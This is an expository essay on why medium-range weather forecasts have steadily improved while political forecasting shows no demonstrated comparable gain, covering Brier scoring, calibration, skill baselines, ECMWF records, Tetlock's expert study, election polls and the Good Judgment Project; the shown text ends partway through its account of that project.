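# Why weather prediction improved steadily while political forecasting stalled, and which of the two AI forecasting resembles

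## How weather and political forecasts are scored

Weather services mainly use numerical weather prediction, which computes the future state of the atmosphere step by step from its measured present state. In geopolitical forecasting, people or computer models give probabilities for events such as wars, elections, treaties and changes of government. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, found that weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of range per decade. Nobody has shown a comparable improvement in political forecasting, although researchers dispute whether it has stalled. The difference may come from the daily feedback weather forecasters receive, from the physical laws, measurements and institutions that support them, or from politics being harder to predict. The explanation matters for the younger field of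 forecasting what AI systems will be able to do and what risks they will bring, because it bears on whether those forecasts can improve as weather forecasts did. Comparing the fields requires knowing how each measures accuracy.

### Lead time and resolution

A forecast's lead time is how far ahead of the event it is issued. A forecast issued on Monday for Friday has a lead time of four days. Accuracy usually falls as lead time grows, so weather centres score each lead time separately. They can then express progress in days. If a centre's six-day forecasts are as accurate this year as its five-day forecasts were ten years ago, the centre has gained a day of lead time.

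A forecasting question resolves when its outcome is known and the forecast can be scored. Weather forecasts resolve as soon as the forecast day arrives. The recorded outcome is still an estimate because instruments make errors, but JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference website on checking forecasts, explains that verifiers can usually ignore those errors because they are much smaller than the forecast's.

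Political questions need more care, because they must be worded so that nobody can dispute the answer afterwards. The best-known set comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, most of them about events more than a month and less than a year away (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person during 2013. It would resolve "yes" on the day of the first such death, or "no" if the year ended without one.

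### The Brier score

Both fields score probability forecasts with the Brier score. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, that forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the forecast scores 0.8² = 0.64. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

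The original version of the score counts every possible outcome. A forecaster who gives 80% to "yes" also gives 20% to "no", so if the event happens, each outcome adds 0.04 to the score, for a total of 0.08. For a question with two outcomes, the original version is always double the version that counts only one, and it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The IARPA tournament used the original version (*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015).

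The reason for squaring is that it leaves the forecaster nothing to gain by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, from a website that collects public forecasts, shows the problem with a simpler rule, under which forecasters earn as many points as the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely, and says so, expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points. The same person expects 0.80 points by claiming certainty, so the rule pays people to overstate. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *p* and states *q* expects to pay

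*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the term (*q* − *p*)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. In the example, an honest forecast gets an average penalty of 0.16, while a false claim of certainty gets 0.20. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when only an honest forecast minimizes the average penalty.

The Brier score began in meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters to predict something other than what they thought would happen, to get a better score. His colleagues tried the new score for several months on forecasts of rain over six-hour periods. Some objected at first, which Brier put down partly to misunderstanding and partly to disappointment at how seldom they could predict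 rain with much confidence.

Researchers studying politics took up this kind of scoring decades later. Between 1987 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability judgements from political experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes his resulting 2005 book as the first large-scale exercise of its kind in geopolitics. IARPA later ran a tournament that used Brier's own formula for scoring.

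Published scores are easy to misread because both versions are in use. The best individual forecaster in the second year of the IARPA tournament scored 0.14, according to Kokotajlo. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives scores on its benchmark, ForecastBench, of 0.086 for superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 0.103 for the best AI systems at the time. ForecastBench uses the version that runs from 0 to 1, so the tournament score must be converted to roughly 0.07 before it is compared with them. Without the conversion, it looks worse than both. Even with it, the comparison means little, because the questions were different and may have been easier or harder.

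### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The table shows three invented forecasters answering the same ten questions, scored on the 0-to-1 scale.

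| Question | Did it happen? | Fence-sitter | Sorter | Exaggerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | yes | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | no | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | yes | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | no | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | no | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.25** | **0.16** | **0.20** |

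The fence-sitter is perfectly calibrated, since five of the ten events happened, as a 50% forecast implies. But the forecasts are useless because they don't show which events are more likely. The sorter is equally well calibrated. Four of the five events given 80% happened, as did one of the five given 20%, and these forecasts do separate likely events from unlikely ones. The exaggerator separates the questions in the same way but claims certainty and is wrong twice, scoring 0.20. A timid forecaster who said 60% and 40% where the sorter said 80% and 20% would get the same score.

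In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. The sorter's score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16, the exaggerator's is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20, and the fence-sitter's is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Murphy's decomposition works best when all the questions are of one kind. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out that it makes sense to compute how often it rains, but not how often "option A" comes true across a list that mixes elections, stock indexes and disease counts. The same forecasts get different calibration and discrimination figures depending on which answer the analyst labels A, so Merkle and Hartman average over many possible labellings. Tetlock's earlier study had more uniform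 questions. As Collins summarises it in *Expert Political judgment*, experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and Tetlock scored their calibration and discrimination.

### Baselines and skill

Some things are easy to predict, and a good score on them proves little. JWGFVR's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. To allow for this, forecasters compare their score with that of a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast must beat. Meteorologists mostly use persistence, which assumes no change from the latest observation, and climatology, which assumes the long-term average for the place and season. Skill is accuracy measured as improvement over the baseline:

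skill = 1 − (score of the forecast ÷ score of the baseline).

A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse. With the fence-sitter's constant 50% as the baseline, the sorter has a skill of 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36 and the exaggerator 0.20. Brier's paper gives an example of ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on the original version of the Brier score. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts had a skill of about 0.55. Either version of the Brier score gives the same skill on two-outcome questions, because the factor of two between them cancels.

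Skill matters most for rare events. Suppose a kind of crisis strikes 2 countries in 100 each year. An analyst who gives every country 2% scores 0.02, far better than the sorter's 0.16, without knowing anything about any particular country. Measured against the average frequency, the analyst's skill is zero. A difference in raw Brier scores between two periods, or two sets of questions, may therefore reflect how hard the questions were rather than skill. The organisers of the IARPA tournament avoided easy questions by choosing ones on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

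Choosing the baseline is harder in politics than in meteorology, because a one-off question has no obvious long-term average. One of Tetlock's baselines for his experts was a rule that gave each of the three outcomes the same probability. Kokotajlo reports that giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.53 on the IARPA questions in the second year. The score would be 0.50 if every question had two possible answers, but some had up to five. The tournament also used its control group as a baseline. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, reported beating that group by 60% in the first year, which Kokotajlo takes to mean that its Brier score was 60% lower, a skill of 0.60 against the control group. Such a figure depends as much on the control group's accuracy as on the team's.

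The tournament's scores also mix lead times. Forecasters could revise their probabilities every day. IARPA scored each day's forecast, averaged the scores over the life of the question and then averaged across questions, so a question open for months counted no more than one open for a week. If a forecaster moves from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90% over four days and the event then happens, the daily scores are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and the question's score is 0.075. This average rewards early accuracy but, unlike a weather centre's figures, does not show how good the forecast was at any particular lead time.

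### The standard measure for weather

The Brier score suits events that either happen or do not. A computer forecast of the atmosphere is instead a map of numbers, and weather services have for decades judged such maps mainly by the anomaly correlation. The map usually shows the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height is around 5 km, and its highs and lows, called ridges and troughs, steer the weather below.

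To compute the measure, the service subtracts the seasonal average at each point from both the forecast height and the height that actually occurred, then correlates the two sets of departures. Without the subtraction, the change of seasons would make forecast and reality look misleadingly alike (European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts [ECMWF], 2015). A correlation of 100% means that the patterns match perfectly, and 0% means that they are unrelated. If all departures were the same size, a correlation of 60% would mean that the forecast correctly put the height above or below average at four out of five points.

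*Medium Range Forecast Model 500mb Forecast Skill Levels 1982-1990* (Hirano, 1991) tabulates the measure for the American weather service's global model. These figures are for the Northern Hemisphere in the winter of 1988–89, with persistence for comparison.

| Lead time | Model: correlation | "No change": correlation | Model's error ÷ error of forecasting the seasonal average |
|---|---|---|---|
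| 1 day | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 3 days | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 5 days | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 7 days | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 8 days | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 10 days | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.11 |

Meteorologists treat 60% as the minimum for a useful forecast, and Bauer and colleagues call anything above 80% highly accurate. The 60% line comes from experience. Krishnamurti, Rajendran and colleagues (2003) report in *Improved Skill for the Anomaly Correlation of Geopotential Heights at 500 hPa* that people who watched forecast charts found the ridges and troughs began to be in the right places above 60%.

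Arithmetic gives the 60% line some support. If the forecast departures are as large on average as the real ones, the squared error of the forecast is 2 × (1 − correlation) times the squared error of forecasting the seasonal average. At a correlation of 50% the two errors are equal, as the table shows at eight days. At 60% the forecast's squared error is 20% smaller, a skill of 0.20. The useful range of a forecasting system is the lead time at which its correlation falls to 60%, which was seven days in that winter.

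Krishnamurti and colleagues recall that Fred Sanders, a meteorologist at MIT, liked to say that the measure "was not weather", because people care about rain and storms. The usual reply was that a forecast that puts ridges and troughs in the wrong places has little chance of getting the rain right.

The correlation is also higher when unusual weather patterns stay in place. Between 1988 and 1989, the American model's useful range in the Northern Hemisphere grew by 0.8 days in both winter and spring. The "no change" forecasts also improved, and Hirano concluded that about a third of the model's gain came from more persistent weather.

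## What the two records show

### Weather forecasts since 1981

Bauer and colleagues plot the anomaly correlation from 1981 to 2013 for forecasts three, five, seven and ten days ahead, with separate curves for the northern and southern hemispheres outside the tropics. The gain of about one day per decade holds for forecasts from three to ten days ahead.

Forecast skill in the southern hemisphere started well below that in the northern hemisphere and caught up after 1999. Most of the southern hemisphere is ocean, with few weather stations, and satellites were the first instruments to cover it fully. Bauer and colleagues attribute the catching-up to a new way of using satellite data, called four-dimensional variational assimilation. Forecasters estimate the present state of the atmosphere by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. The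 four-dimensional method finds the state that best fits all the observations taken over several hours. ECMWF adopted it in 1997, and the French, British, Japanese, Canadian and US Navy centres followed between 2000 and 2009.

The series also shows how much the useful range of forecasts has grown. Lynch (2010), in *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, recalls that when European countries set up ECMWF in the 1970s, skill at ten days was "little more than a dream". By 2010 forecasts stayed useful, with a correlation above 60%, until about day eight on average. In February 2010 the monthly average for the northern hemisphere stayed above 60% to day ten. That month ran about two days ahead of the average, so single months and seasons are poor evidence of a trend, and the American model's seven useful days in 1988–89 came from a single season.

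### The latest weather scores

In ECMWF's annual verification report, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) track the lead time at which the correlation drops to 80%, the stricter threshold for a highly accurate forecast. This lead time stayed high over the latest year, but they saw no clear improvement. A gain of one day per decade is only a tenth of a day per year, which ordinary year-to-year differences in the weather easily hide. They also note that single forecasts have improved somewhat less than ensembles, which are sets of forecasts run from slightly different starting states to show how uncertain the outcome is.

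The average error of the six-day forecast gave a clearer signal, falling to its lowest value on record in both hemispheres. Slightly more persistent weather probably helped in the southern hemisphere. In the northern hemisphere the weather became less persistent, which made the "no change" forecast worse, but ECMWF's still improved.

ECMWF also distinguishes better forecasting from easier weather by scoring forecasts that start from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made by running one fixed assimilation system over old observations. The system behind those forecasts stays the same, so their accuracy changes mostly with how predictable the weather was. The gap in accuracy between them and the current forecasts measures progress. From 2022, for example, ECMWF's rain forecasts got worse, but the ERA5 forecasts did too, so Haiden and colleagues blame the weather rather than the forecasting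 system. The rain scores have since recovered.

In November 2024, ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model and its data assimilation, and the ensemble's five-day forecasts reached their best scores so far relative to ERA5. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier call this the biggest gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011. ECMWF's advisory committee, whose opinion appears in the same article, compared it instead with an upgrade "several years ago". Both accounts are consistent with a record that improves in uneven steps, even though the long-run average looks smooth.

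The table gives longer trends. The first two rows come from Haiden (2026), *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, and the last two from the 2025 report. An ensemble forecast's error is measured by a score that accounts for the ensemble's whole spread, and it counts as large if it exceeds 5 °C for temperature or 4 metres per second for wind.

| What ECMWF forecasts | Change in error | Period |
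|---|---|---|
| Temperature about 1.5 km up, five days ahead | Average error down 40% | Since 1985 |
| Temperature near the ground, five days ahead | Average error down 25% | 30 years |
| Temperature near the ground, ensemble | Share of large errors down from about 7% to 3% | 20 years |
| Wind near the ground, ensemble | Share of large errors down from just under 4% to 3% | Recent years |

Forecasts of the weather people feel have improved more slowly than forecasts of the large-scale flow above it. Part of the difference comes from checking forecasts against weather stations, which each measure one spot, while the model forecasts an average over a square several kilometres wide. Better forecasts cannot remove the error this mismatch adds.

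Since 2025 ECMWF has also run a machine-learning system, AIFS, which learned from ERA5 and starts from the same measured state as the physics-based model. Haiden and colleagues estimate the lead of machine-learning forecasts at about a third of a day, or roughly three years of progress at the historical pace. Haiden and Chevallier report errors typically 5–15% lower than the physics-based system's at medium range. AIFS places tropical cyclones more accurately but makes them too weak. Its grid spacing is 31 km, against 9 km for the physics-based model, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. Its lead tends to shrink over time unless its developers retrain it on recent data.

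All these gains are in forecasts for the first two weeks or so. Haiden and Chevallier report rising skill in the second week, but only a marginally significant trend in weeks three and four. ECMWF's seasonal forecasts had modest skill in 2025, and its committee noted that they missed a cold winter in North America. Lynch wrote in 2010 that seasonal forecasts had not yet achieved significant skill in temperate latitudes, particularly Europe. The exception is the tropical Pacific, where Bauer and colleagues say forecasters can predict sea temperatures three to four months ahead.

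The steady improvement in weather forecasting has been at lead times of three to ten days, whereas political forecasters usually work months or years ahead. At those longer lead times, weather forecasters in Europe and North America have had much less success.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The main record of political forecasting before 2011 is Tetlock's 2005 study of experts. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), the idea came to Tetlock in 1984 at a meeting of a committee on American–Soviet relations. Renowned specialists made confident predictions that contradicted one another, and none changed their minds after hearing the others' arguments. Tetlock began collecting forecasts he could score, recruiting 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living and had more than 12 years of experience on average.

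Published accounts differ on how many forecasts the experts made. *Why Experts Get Future Wrong* (2011), a review of a book on prediction by the journalist Dan Gardner, gives 27,451. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, give about 28,000, and *Forecasting Tournaments* about 29,000. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives 82,361. The last figure is almost exactly three times the first, probably because each question offered three outcomes and the larger figure counts the probability of each outcome separately. That would mean the experts made about 27,000 forecasts, or nearly 100 each.

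The three-outcome questions covered both quantities and events. One question in Collins' summary asked whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Others asked whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, or whether there would be open war on the Korean peninsula. Most questions covered the next one, three or five years. Tetlock asked experts about their own fields and about fields they knew less well.

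He then compared them with several benchmarks. The weakest was chance, which gave every outcome equal probability and which Tetlock likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Next came extrapolation rules that predicted more of the same. The strongest were statistical models that predicted a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than extrapolation. The statistical models outperformed all the experts as well as the simpler methods, and Collins describes their margin over the experts as vast.

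Knowledge helped up to a point. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, did much worse than the experts. Among the experts, though, extra expertise helped little. Specialists struggled to forecast their own subject better than experts from other fields did, and years of experience made no difference. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that the benefit of knowledge flattens out at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

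Much of the experts' poor record came from overconfidence. Events they gave little or no chance happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about 27% of the time. An expert could have corrected some of these calibration errors without learning anything new about politics, by giving less extreme probabilities.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The average hid a difference between two kinds of forecaster, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes. He took the names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had quoted an ancient Greek poem's line that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite theory to every subject, built up arguments for it and often described events as certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources, looked for objections and preferred to say "maybe". Most experts fell somewhere between the two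 extremes.

Hedgehogs did worse than chance. Foxes beat chance and sometimes beat extrapolation, though never by much. According to Collins, foxes were better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, so their advantage did not come only from hedging. Political views, qualifications and access to secret information did not separate good forecasters from bad.

One reason for the gap was how each group handled surprises. Tetlock used the odds experts had stated earlier to calculate how much they should have changed their minds after an unexpected result. Foxes changed theirs by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the theory that had just failed.

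Two other results make the foxes' advantage look less like a fixed gift. When Tetlock averaged the forecasts of all the hedgehogs, their extreme errors cancelled out, and the average was about as accurate as the average of the foxes. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Tetlock also asked experts whether Quebec would leave Canada, then asked again with the future split into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1 both times, but with the detailed scenarios they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among foxes, who found something plausible in almost every story. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the exercise left their forecasts no better than the hedgehogs'.

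### How much the study proves

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but objected, in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), that its sample of questions was severely selected. As Collins explains the argument, the questions were hard, and the three possible answers already excluded absurd predictions, such as growth of a million per cent, which made random guessing score better than it otherwise would have.

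The choice of questions could greatly change how skilled experts appear, as some invented numbers show. With three outcomes, giving each a probability of one third scores 0.67 on the original Brier scale, whatever happens. Suppose experts score 0.60 on the hard questions, which is a skill of 0.10 against chance. Now add the same number of easy questions, such as whether Switzerland will still be a democracy next year, and suppose the experts score 0.05 on those. Their average falls to 0.325 and their skill rises to 0.51, although they know no more than before. A finding that experts are "barely better than chance" therefore depends as much on which questions they were asked as on what they know.

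The objection is a weaker defence of the experts when they are compared with extrapolation, because a rule that predicts more of the same would also do well on the easy questions, most of which have the answer "no change". Collins similarly argues that simple rules are the right benchmark and that the experts do poorly against them. His partial defence of the experts is that they were filling in a survey, probably off the top of their heads and with no reputation at stake. An analyst with a week to study one question might do better.

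Tetlock later complained that reviewers had exaggerated the failure. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out that his earlier study never showed that experts were no better than a chimpanzee. They add that it did not show forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile, because it had almost no data that far ahead. Accuracy did fall as events became more distant, at a rate that varied with the region, period and subject.

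Their paper adds a small test of longer lead times. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had also asked some experts for the chance that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 for the chance that borders would change. By 2022 he could score the answers. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, which shows that some political knowledge can improve forecasts decades ahead on relatively predictable subjects. The researchers had chosen these two subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, since both change slowly but often enough to test them. They also list the test's weaknesses, including small samples, a crude definition of expertise and little time for the forecasters to think.

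These results compare experts with rules, or foxes with hedgehogs, over a whole period, so they don't show a trend. To tell whether experts in 2000 forecast better than experts in 1988, Tetlock would have needed questions of equal difficulty in both years. Gardner and Tetlock note that the turbulence of the times varied during the study, which included the collapse of the Soviet Union.

### Election polls

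The record for elections is longer, because pollsters have published figures before them for decades and there is always a result to check those figures against. A poll measures how people say they will vote, so it is a forecast only if the reader treats it as one, but its error is easy to compute and comparable across elections.

In *Election polling errors across time and space* (2018), Will Jennings and Christopher Wlezien compared more than 30,000 national polls with the results of 351 general elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. They tested whether polls had become less reliable, as commentators often said after a few conspicuous misses, and found that recent errors were not unusual. The polls also showed nothing like the steady improvement in weather forecasts.

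Polls are limited evidence for two reasons. The last polls before an election are taken only days ahead, so they test a much easier task than predicting the winner a year ahead. And if voters have become harder to reach, polling methods may have improved even though the error stayed steady. Weather centres can check for this sort of effect with ERA5, but pollsters cannot repeat last month's election polls with the methods of 1980.

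### Did political forecasting stall?

People who say that political forecasting stalled can point to the polls and to Tetlock's experts. Pollsters have had decades of practice, with a clear result to check their work against each time, yet their errors have stayed in the same range. Experts with doctorates and long careers made less accurate forecasts than a very simple rule did. If knowing more than a newspaper reader doesn't improve forecasts, as Gardner and Tetlock suggest, more research on politics probably wouldn't make them much better.

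The other side answers that, apart from polls, hardly anyone checked how accurate political forecasts were. Gardner and Tetlock wrote in 2011 that governments and companies spent vast sums on forecasts and little or nothing on checking them. As an example, they describe how the future economist Kenneth Arrow, a young statistician during the Second World War, found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

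On this view, political forecasting was like weather forecasting before forecasters checked their predictions against outcomes, and it improved once somebody organised a contest. The main evidence is the IARPA tournament, where the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to run, far outscored the control group. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said the tournament made him see his older results differently, because it suggested that researchers could both find talented forecasters and train them.

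The tournament is good evidence that some ways of forecasting politics work better than others, because the team and the control group answered the same questions over the same months. But it compares methods within one period, so unlike a weather series, it can't show whether forecasting improved over time. Tetlock's earlier study can't serve as a baseline because its questions were mostly about events further in the future. Even forecasters with the same ability would have scored better in the tournament.

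"Stalled" is therefore too strong, because it implies that somebody measured political forecasting over time and found no improvement. Outside election polls, there is too little evidence to tell whether it has improved. It is safer to say that nobody has demonstrated an improvement comparable to the one in weather forecasting.

### Why politics has no equivalent series

A weather centre forecasts the same quantities at the same places every day, but a political question can't be reused once it resolves. We now know whether a violent incident killed someone in the South China Sea in 2013, and the same question about 2023 concerns a different situation. Yearly averages for superforecasters would therefore be hard to compare, because each year's score would come from new questions.

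The way organisers choose questions makes this worse. Wharton Magazine's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* quotes a warning that researchers can make forecasters look bad with intractable questions or good with easy ones. The IARPA organisers tried to avoid both by taking questions from the intelligence community and applying their 10%-to-90% rule. The rule is sensible for ranking forecasters against each other but flawed for measuring progress, because what counts as a reasonable answer depends on how well people can forecast at the time. If analysts learned to predict coups so well that most cases became obvious, the organisers would drop those cases and keep the doubtful ones, and the average score would hardly change. Weather centres score their forecasts for every day, including the easy ones, so their scores reflect their progress.

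Political forecasting also lacks a fixed method to compare forecasts against, as weather forecasting has in ERA5. In principle, an old statistical model or a "no change" rule could serve this purpose. Researchers could apply the same one every year to recurring quantities, such as inflation, changes of government or deaths in armed conflict, and report how much better the forecasters did. Competitions to predict armed conflict come closest to this. But the method only works for things that can be counted regularly, which leaves out many of the questions governments care about most.

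Finally, the number of questions is small. The sorter in the earlier example averages 0.16, but on any set of 100 independent questions luck will typically move that score by about 0.024 in either direction. The average error of ECMWF's forecasts of temperature near the ground fell by about 1% a year. If political forecasters improved as fast, their squared error, which the Brier score measures, would fall by about 18% over ten years, from 0.16 to 0.13. With 100 questions at the start of the decade and 100 at the end, luck would typically change the difference between the two scores by about 0.034, which is more than the improvement. To distinguish the improvement from luck with reasonable confidence, the organisers would need roughly 550 questions in each period, all equally hard and independent.

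Political questions are seldom independent, because one war or financial crisis can determine the answers to dozens of them. The 27,000 forecasts in Tetlock's study have the same problem, since many experts answered the same questions and a single surprise could make them all wrong. Political forecasting could have improved as fast as near-ground temperature forecasting for a decade, and a tournament of ordinary size might not have detected it.

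## The view that frequent feedback made the difference

Some researchers think frequent feedback explains much of the difference between the two fields. Anyone can check a forecast of rain for tomorrow by tomorrow night, but Tetlock's political experts had to wait one, three or five years to learn whether they had been right. On this view, weather forecasters improved because they learned every day how far off they had been, while political forecasters had little to learn from, since outcomes came late and hardly anyone scored their forecasts. If that is right, political forecasters should do better once somebody scores them regularly.

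### When people learn from experience

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe when experience produces skill. They had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, without comparing options. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure.

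They agreed that skill needs a regular environment, where cues reliably point to what will happen. People also need the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses caring for newborns in intensive care have both. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though they could not at first explain how. Stock traders lack a regular environment, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

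People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell how a doctor in the early twentieth century often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's study as evidence that people don't develop skill at long-term political forecasting. But they mainly blame the environment, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If they are right, faster feedback would not have made the experts better forecasters.

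They conclude from the experts' failure to beat newspaper readers that politics is unpredictable, but the experts also had poor feedback, and either could explain the failure. Tetlock's statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin, so at least some of the outcomes followed patterns that the experts missed.

Kahneman's remarks on intelligence analysts also support the feedback view. Analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous. They can then apply the confidence they earned predicting next week's events to events years away. Weather forecasters have a milder version of this problem. They are better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at predicting hail, which is rarer and so gives them less practice, though it may also be harder to predict.

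### Rain forecasters

American rain forecasts are the usual example of skill built on feedback. The Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, began giving the public percentage chances of rain in 1955, and the National Weather Service began doing so nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from these programmes and experimental ones that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

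In an experiment from November 1972 to March 1973, fourteen forecasters at the Weather Service office in St. Louis stated the chance of rain for three successive twelve-hour periods on each shift. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, compared these forecasts with readings from twenty rain gauges around the city. The average stated chance of rain at a point in the area was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual frequency of rain. The forecasts were a little too high when rain was unlikely and a little too low when it was likely.

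The forecasters did much worse when asked for the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Their average answer was 24%, but in 33% of the periods at least one gauge recorded rain. In 59 of 771 cases, a forecaster gave rain somewhere in the area a lower chance than rain at one particular gauge, although the chance for the whole area can't be lower than the chance for a gauge within it.

The same people were forecasting the same storms, so the feedback view offers a natural explanation. In their daily work they forecast rain at a point, and the Weather Service measured it at a single official gauge, but they had no such practice with the area as a whole. They may also have paid little attention to the distinction, since three times out of four they gave the same figure for everything the experimenters asked.

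If the first explanation is right, skill at estimating probabilities for one kind of question may not carry over to another, so political forecasters would need feedback on political questions.

### Where rain forecasts went wrong

Rain forecasts have been much less reliable at longer lead times. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 169,163 forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American television and internet service, for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. Measured against the average frequency of rain, the forecasts had a skill of 0.36 for the same day, 0.16 at three days and almost zero at seven. At eight days the skill was −0.12, which is worse than forecasting the average of about 21% every time.

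Forecasts eight days ahead normally have little skill, but a forecaster can still keep them calibrated by staying close to the 21% base rate of rain. The Weather Channel instead gave a 60% chance of rain in nearly a quarter of its eight-day forecasts and a 50% chance in fewer than 1%. After its nine-day forecasts, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever probability the service had published.

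The Weather Channel's meteorologists seldom changed the computer's forecasts beyond six days, so at that range the public saw raw computer output. When they did make changes, they added a good deal of skill but also introduced an error. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspect the editing software caused this. Meteorologists changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", and a program then adjusted the probability, apparently treating all chances below 30% as much the same.

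Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, confirmed these findings with a much larger set of forecasts from 2008 to 2010. Outcomes arrive every day for both eight-day and one-day forecasts, so frequent feedback was available for both. Feedback helps only if somebody compares the forecasts with the outcomes and corrects later forecasts.

### The Good Judgment Project

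The IARPA tournament gave political forecasters clear questions and regular scores, much like those rain forecasters get. Each research group recruited its own forecasters and sent IARPA daily probabilities. According to Kokotajlo, the Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat other university teams by 30% to 70%. After the second year, IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

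*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the project also ran on its own volunteers. The first season, from September 2011 to April 2012, began with 2,246 people. Entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. Some volunteers traded on a prediction market, where prices serve as forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned the other 1,593 to groups that differed in training and in how they worked.

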